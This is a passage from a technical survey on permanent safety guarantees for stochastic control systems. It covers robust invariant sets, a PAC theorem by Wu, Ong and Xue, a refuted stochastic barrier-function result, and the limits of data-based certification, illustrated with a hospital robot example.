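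The risk can also shrink in a bounded region if the noise fades as the system settles. In *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020) use this kind of behaviour in continuous time by looking for a function that is large on the unsafe states and whose expected value falls exponentially. Such a function exists, for example, for some systems in which the random pushes are proportional to the distance from a target. The target is then an absorbing set, because the pushes vanish there. The function bounds the probability of any failure after a time T by a number that decreases exponentially with T. Feng, Chen and colleagues choose T to make this number negligible, and then need a finite-time method only for the period before T.

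### When permanent safety requires a robust invariant set

An absorbing set depends on the probabilities of the disturbances, which an engineer rarely knows. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, connect it to the robust invariant sets of worst-case control. Their theorem concerns a system x_{t+1} = f(x_t, w_t) with the following properties:

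- The function f is continuous and already includes the controller.
- The disturbances w_t are independent and all have the same distribution.
- The disturbances fill a known compact range, so that every neighbourhood of every value in the range has positive probability.
- The safe set is compact.

Under these conditions, some state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a non-empty compact robust invariant set.

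One direction is immediate, because a system that starts in a robust invariant set never leaves it. For the converse, let V(x) be the probability that a system starting in state x stays safe forever, and suppose V(x) > 0 for some x. The proof has three steps.

1. Continuity and compactness ensure that V reaches a maximum M on the safe set. Let S be the set of states where V = M.
2. For a state in S, the average of V over the possible next states must equal M. No next state has a value above M, so the next state is in S with probability 1. The system therefore stays in S forever with probability 1, which means that M = 1.
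3. Suppose some disturbance in the range could still take the system from a state in S to a state outside it. Because S is closed and f is continuous, all sufficiently similar disturbances would do the same. Together they have positive probability, which contradicts step 2. Hence S is a robust invariant set.

A small change in the range of the disturbances can therefore determine whether a system can stay safe forever. Take x_{t+1} = w_t with the safe set |x| ≤ 1. If w_t is uniform between −1 and 1, the system is safe forever. If it is uniform between −1.01 and 1.01, about 1% of steps end outside the safe set, the probability of surviving 100 steps is 37%, and the probability of surviving forever is zero.

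Bounding the disturbance does not by itself keep a system safe indefinitely. Byl and Tedrake cut off their slope distribution at 10 degrees from the mean, so the ground never rises by more than 2 degrees per step. But by their equation of motion, two such rises in a row stop the wheel from any speed in the model. No set of rolling speeds is therefore robustly invariant, and the wheel is certain to stop eventually.

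Independence matters too. Suppose one robot in 100 receives a badly balanced load, which it carries permanently and which eventually makes it hit a wall, while the other 99 receive loads that never cause a crash. Before a robot receives its load, it has a 99% chance of staying safe forever, even though no robust invariant set allows for both kinds of load.

### A mistaken claim in continuous time

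*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, a 2020 paper on systems with continuous random motion, appeared to avoid this requirement. It includes a theorem that a system stays safe forever with probability 1 if the expected rate of change of h is always at least −h. This is the barrier condition in expectation, and a controller could often satisfy it with moderate inputs.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem with a simple example. Let x follow Brownian motion, a continuous random walk with no preferred direction, and let h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −h whenever h is positive. But Brownian motion that starts at zero has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance t after time t, so it is negative with probability 50%. Even if it starts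 at 1, it reaches zero within one unit of time with probability 32%, and within 100 units with probability 92%.

The original proof used induction over the periods between successive crossings of a chosen level. Brownian motion crosses a level infinitely often immediately after first reaching it, so the induction covers each period but never gets past that moment. The discrete-time induction for bounded errors avoids this problem because every step takes the same amount of time.

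So and colleagues report that at least five later papers had relied on the incorrect guarantee. They also give a new proof for a different type of function, the reciprocal barrier function, which tends to infinity at the boundary of the safe set. If this function is 1/h, the controller must push the system away from the boundary at an average rate of at least about σ²/h when h is small, where σ is the strength of the noise in h. If σ² is 0.01 m² per second, the required speed is 1 m/s at a clearance of 1 cm and 10 m/s at 1 mm.

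No real motor can do this all the way to the boundary. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) also notes that the inputs must become unbounded there, and Cosner and colleagues object that continuous-time methods generally need controllers that can react infinitely fast. Even unlimited inputs don't guarantee safety. For constant noise, So and colleagues prove that a push that grows like 1/√h still leaves a positive probability of reaching the boundary. A push that grows like 1/h keeps the system from reaching it if the push is at least σ²/(2h).

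### Why recorded errors cannot prove permanent safety

Permanent safety depends on the whole range of possible errors, but a conformal threshold only estimates a quantile of the error. A change in the error distribution can extend that range by any amount while being too small to affect any quantile an engineer could estimate.

Suppose two robots behave identically, except that at each step the second has a 10⁻¹² probability of an error that takes it out of the safe set. The first stays in a robust invariant set and is safe forever, while the second is certain to leave the safe set eventually. In a million recorded steps, the chance of seeing any difference between them is one in a million. A test that certifies the first robot 90% of the time must therefore certify the second at least 89.9999% of the time. This holds for any test based on the recordings, including those that use conformal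 prediction or e-values.

Tkachev and Abate use the same construction to explain a problem in numerical verification. An approximate model can be almost exact at each step and still give the wrong answer over infinite time, because any small probability of jumping out of the safe set changes the probability of permanent safety from 1 to 0.

To prove permanent safety, an engineer must therefore know something beyond the data, such as a physical limit on the error. The engineer can still use recorded errors to make the robot less cautious without weakening the guarantee, as long as the worst-case bound stays in the design.

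### A small margin with a worst-case limit

The hospital robot can use a small conformal margin c and the worst-case margin c_max together. Let the filter require

h(f̂(x_t, u_t)) ≥ max{(1 − γ)·h(x_t) + c, c_max}.

The second term alone ensures safety. If the predicted clearance is at least c_max and the error never exceeds c_max, the next clearance cannot be negative. The first term is the usual tightened barrier condition. A miss can now make the robot approach faster than intended, but it cannot make the robot leave the safe set, however many misses accumulate over the run.

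With γ = 0.2, c = 3 cm and c_max = 10 cm, a stationary robot keeps 15 cm from the wall, instead of the 50 cm required by the usual condition, which uses c_max. The combined requirement is never stricter than the usual condition, so it leaves an admissible command wherever the usual condition does.

In exchange, the robot must react more suddenly. At a clearance of 50 cm, it may plan to be only 43 cm from the wall at the next step, whereas the original condition requires 50 cm. If a series of large errors brings it up to the wall, it must plan to be 10 cm away one step later, which takes its full speed of 1 m/s. The original condition requires the same move at the wall, but a robot following it gets there less often. For a truck, which cannot stop within one step, h would again have to include the braking distance.

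The certified margins of Trakas and colleagues also fall back on c_max, but a miss may take the robot out of the safe set before it returns to c_max.

### Reaching a robust invariant set

A system that starts outside every robust invariant set may still reach one. Wu, Ong and Xue's procedure uses a finite number of recorded disturbances to calculate how likely this is. It requires knowing f and the range of the disturbances, but not their distribution.

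The first stage finds a robust invariant set S by searching for a polynomial that is negative outside the safe set and satisfies a barrier condition for every disturbance in the range. The search uses no recorded disturbances.

The second stage finds a region from which the system is likely to reach S. It looks for another polynomial, r, that is not positive outside the safe set and grows by at least a factor G > 1 at each step until the system reaches S. If r can be at most R in the part of the safe set outside S, and starts at r₀, it can grow for only so long before the system must be in S. The maximum number of steps is

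K = ⌊log_G(R/r₀)⌋ + 1.

The procedure requires r to grow only for the recorded disturbances, rather than for every possible disturbance as a worst-case method would. With enough recordings, the probability that r fails to grow at a given step is at most α from any state in the region. By the product bound, the system reaches S safely with probability at least (1 − α)^K, and then stays there forever. Because K is only the number of steps needed to reach S, the guarantee no longer depends on mission length.

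The whole statement holds with a chosen confidence (99.9% in the experiments) over the recorded disturbances. Unlike the confidence in Mestres and colleagues' work, this confidence does not fall with time, because one set of recordings covers all states and all steps. For a polynomial r of degree 4 in two variables and α = 0.03, the formula requires about 1,530 recorded disturbances.

In one example, the safe set is a disc of radius 1, and each step multiplies both coordinates by 0.5 + (0.4 + ρ²)·w, where ρ is the distance from the centre and w is between −1 and 1. In the worst case, w = 1, the multiplier is 0.9 + ρ², so the distance grows when ρ² > 0.1. The largest robust invariant set is therefore the disc with ρ² ≤ 0.1, which covers 10% of the safe set. But w has a standard deviation of only 0.07, so values near 1 are extremely rare.

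With α = 0.03, the procedure took about three minutes to certify a region covering 87% of the safe set. Within that region, the probability of staying safe forever is at least 97% for states that reach S in one step, 86% for those that need five steps, and 63% for those that need 15. From (0.45, 0), it is at least 94%. An earlier method from the same group, which covers only finite missions, gives a lower bound of 0.97^T after T steps, or about 5% after 100.

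Even the 94% is very cautious. From (0.45, 0), the system moves outwards only if w is above 0.83, nearly 12 standard deviations from zero. The certificate cannot reflect this because its only information about the distribution comes from a limited number of recordings.

Wu, Ong and Xue tested nine systems. The following table gives the share of the safe set certified by each method in four of them, averaged over three runs:

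| System | Robust invariant set alone | Worst-case method for reaching it | Permanent safety at least 80% | Permanent safety at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc (example above) | 10% | 10% | 43% | 74% |
| Two interacting species | 67% | 79% | 89% | 92% |
| Fourth benchmark | 30% | 30% | 57% | 64% |
| Six-dimensional system | 7% | 7% | 19% | 73% |

In the two-species model, some simulated runs from the same starting state left the safe set and others did not, so no worst-case method could have certified that state. The procedure also worked with a poor choice of S. Replacing the original S, which covered 66% of the safe set, with one covering 12% shrank the largest certified region only from 94% to 89%.

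For the hospital robot, S could be a wide lobby where the filter uses c_max, and the risky part could be a doorway on the way there. If crossing the doorway takes 20 steps and the miss rate at each step is at most 0.05%, whatever happened earlier, the robot reaches the lobby safely with a probability of at least 99%. It can then wait there indefinitely. But a robot with deliveries to make has to leave again, and each doorway adds at most another 1% of risk. This kind of guarantee suits a system that has to recover from a disturbance and then settle, or a vehicle that drives to a safe stopping place.

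### Sets that are invariant with a given probability

Some papers call a set "probabilistically invariant" in a sense that does not imply permanent safety. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (Gao et al.) describes a common definition that requires the system to be in the set with probability at least 1 − ε at each time t. A system that meets this requirement may still leave the set at some point in every run.

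For linear systems, engineers can construct such sets using robust control. Hewing and colleagues studied this connection in *On a Correspondence between Probabilistic and Robust Invariant Sets for Linear Systems* (2018). *Robustifying Model Predictive Control of Uncertain Linear Systems with Chance Constraints* (2024) gives a version that uses only the mean and covariance of the disturbance. This version considers disturbances in an ellipsoid around the mean that extends √(n/ε) standard deviations in each direction, where n is the number of state variables. If a set is robustly invariant for all disturbances in this ellipsoid, it contains the state at any given time with probability at least 1 − ε.

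This holds even though disturbances can fall outside the ellipsoid again and again, because a robust invariant set allows for the worst disturbances all pointing in the same direction, whereas independent disturbances partly cancel. For example, suppose x_{t+1} = 0.8·x_t + w_t, where w_t is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 cm. About 95% of disturbances are within 1.96 cm of zero, and the robust invariant set for this range is |x| ≤ 9.8 cm. The long-run standard deviation of x is only 1.67 cm, so the boundary is nearly six standard deviations away. x is certain to leave the set eventually, but on average it is outside at only one step in 240 million, or one step in about nine months at ten steps per second.

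*Data-Driven Controlled Invariant Sets for Gaussian Process State Space Models* (Griffioen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) applies the relation between robust and probabilistic invariance to nonlinear systems with learned models. A Gaussian process model predicts a normal distribution over the next state instead of a single value.

### Is a bounded error realistic for a learned model?

A Gaussian model allows errors of any size, so it rules out permanent safety for any bounded safe set if the noise never fades. This conclusion depends on the tails of the distribution, far beyond any recorded error, where there is no evidence that the model holds. For example, a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s cannot move a kilometre in a tenth of a second, but a Gaussian model gives this a positive probability.

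The error of many learned models is bounded. It has a maximum if the true motion and the model are both continuous and the states, inputs and disturbances all stay within compact sets. But an engineer may not know this maximum, or may know only an upper bound so large that no robust invariant set exists for it. Good accuracy on test data does not bound the maximum, because the maximum may occur at a state that the data do not include.

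Overestimating the range of disturbances is safe, because a robust invariant set for a larger range is also robustly invariant for the true one. However, the larger range may have no such set even when the true range does. This does not show that the robot must fail, because the theorem of Wu, Ong and Xue requires the disturbances to fill the whole range. Underestimating the range invalidates the proof of permanent safety.

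Physical limits also have exceptions, such as a broken sensor, a failed motor or a person pushing the robot. A worst-case guarantee is still useful if these are rare. If they occur with a probability of at most one in a billion per step, and the robot is otherwise safe, the union bound limits the risk of an exit to 0.0006% over a ten-minute delivery and about 32% over a year of continuous driving.
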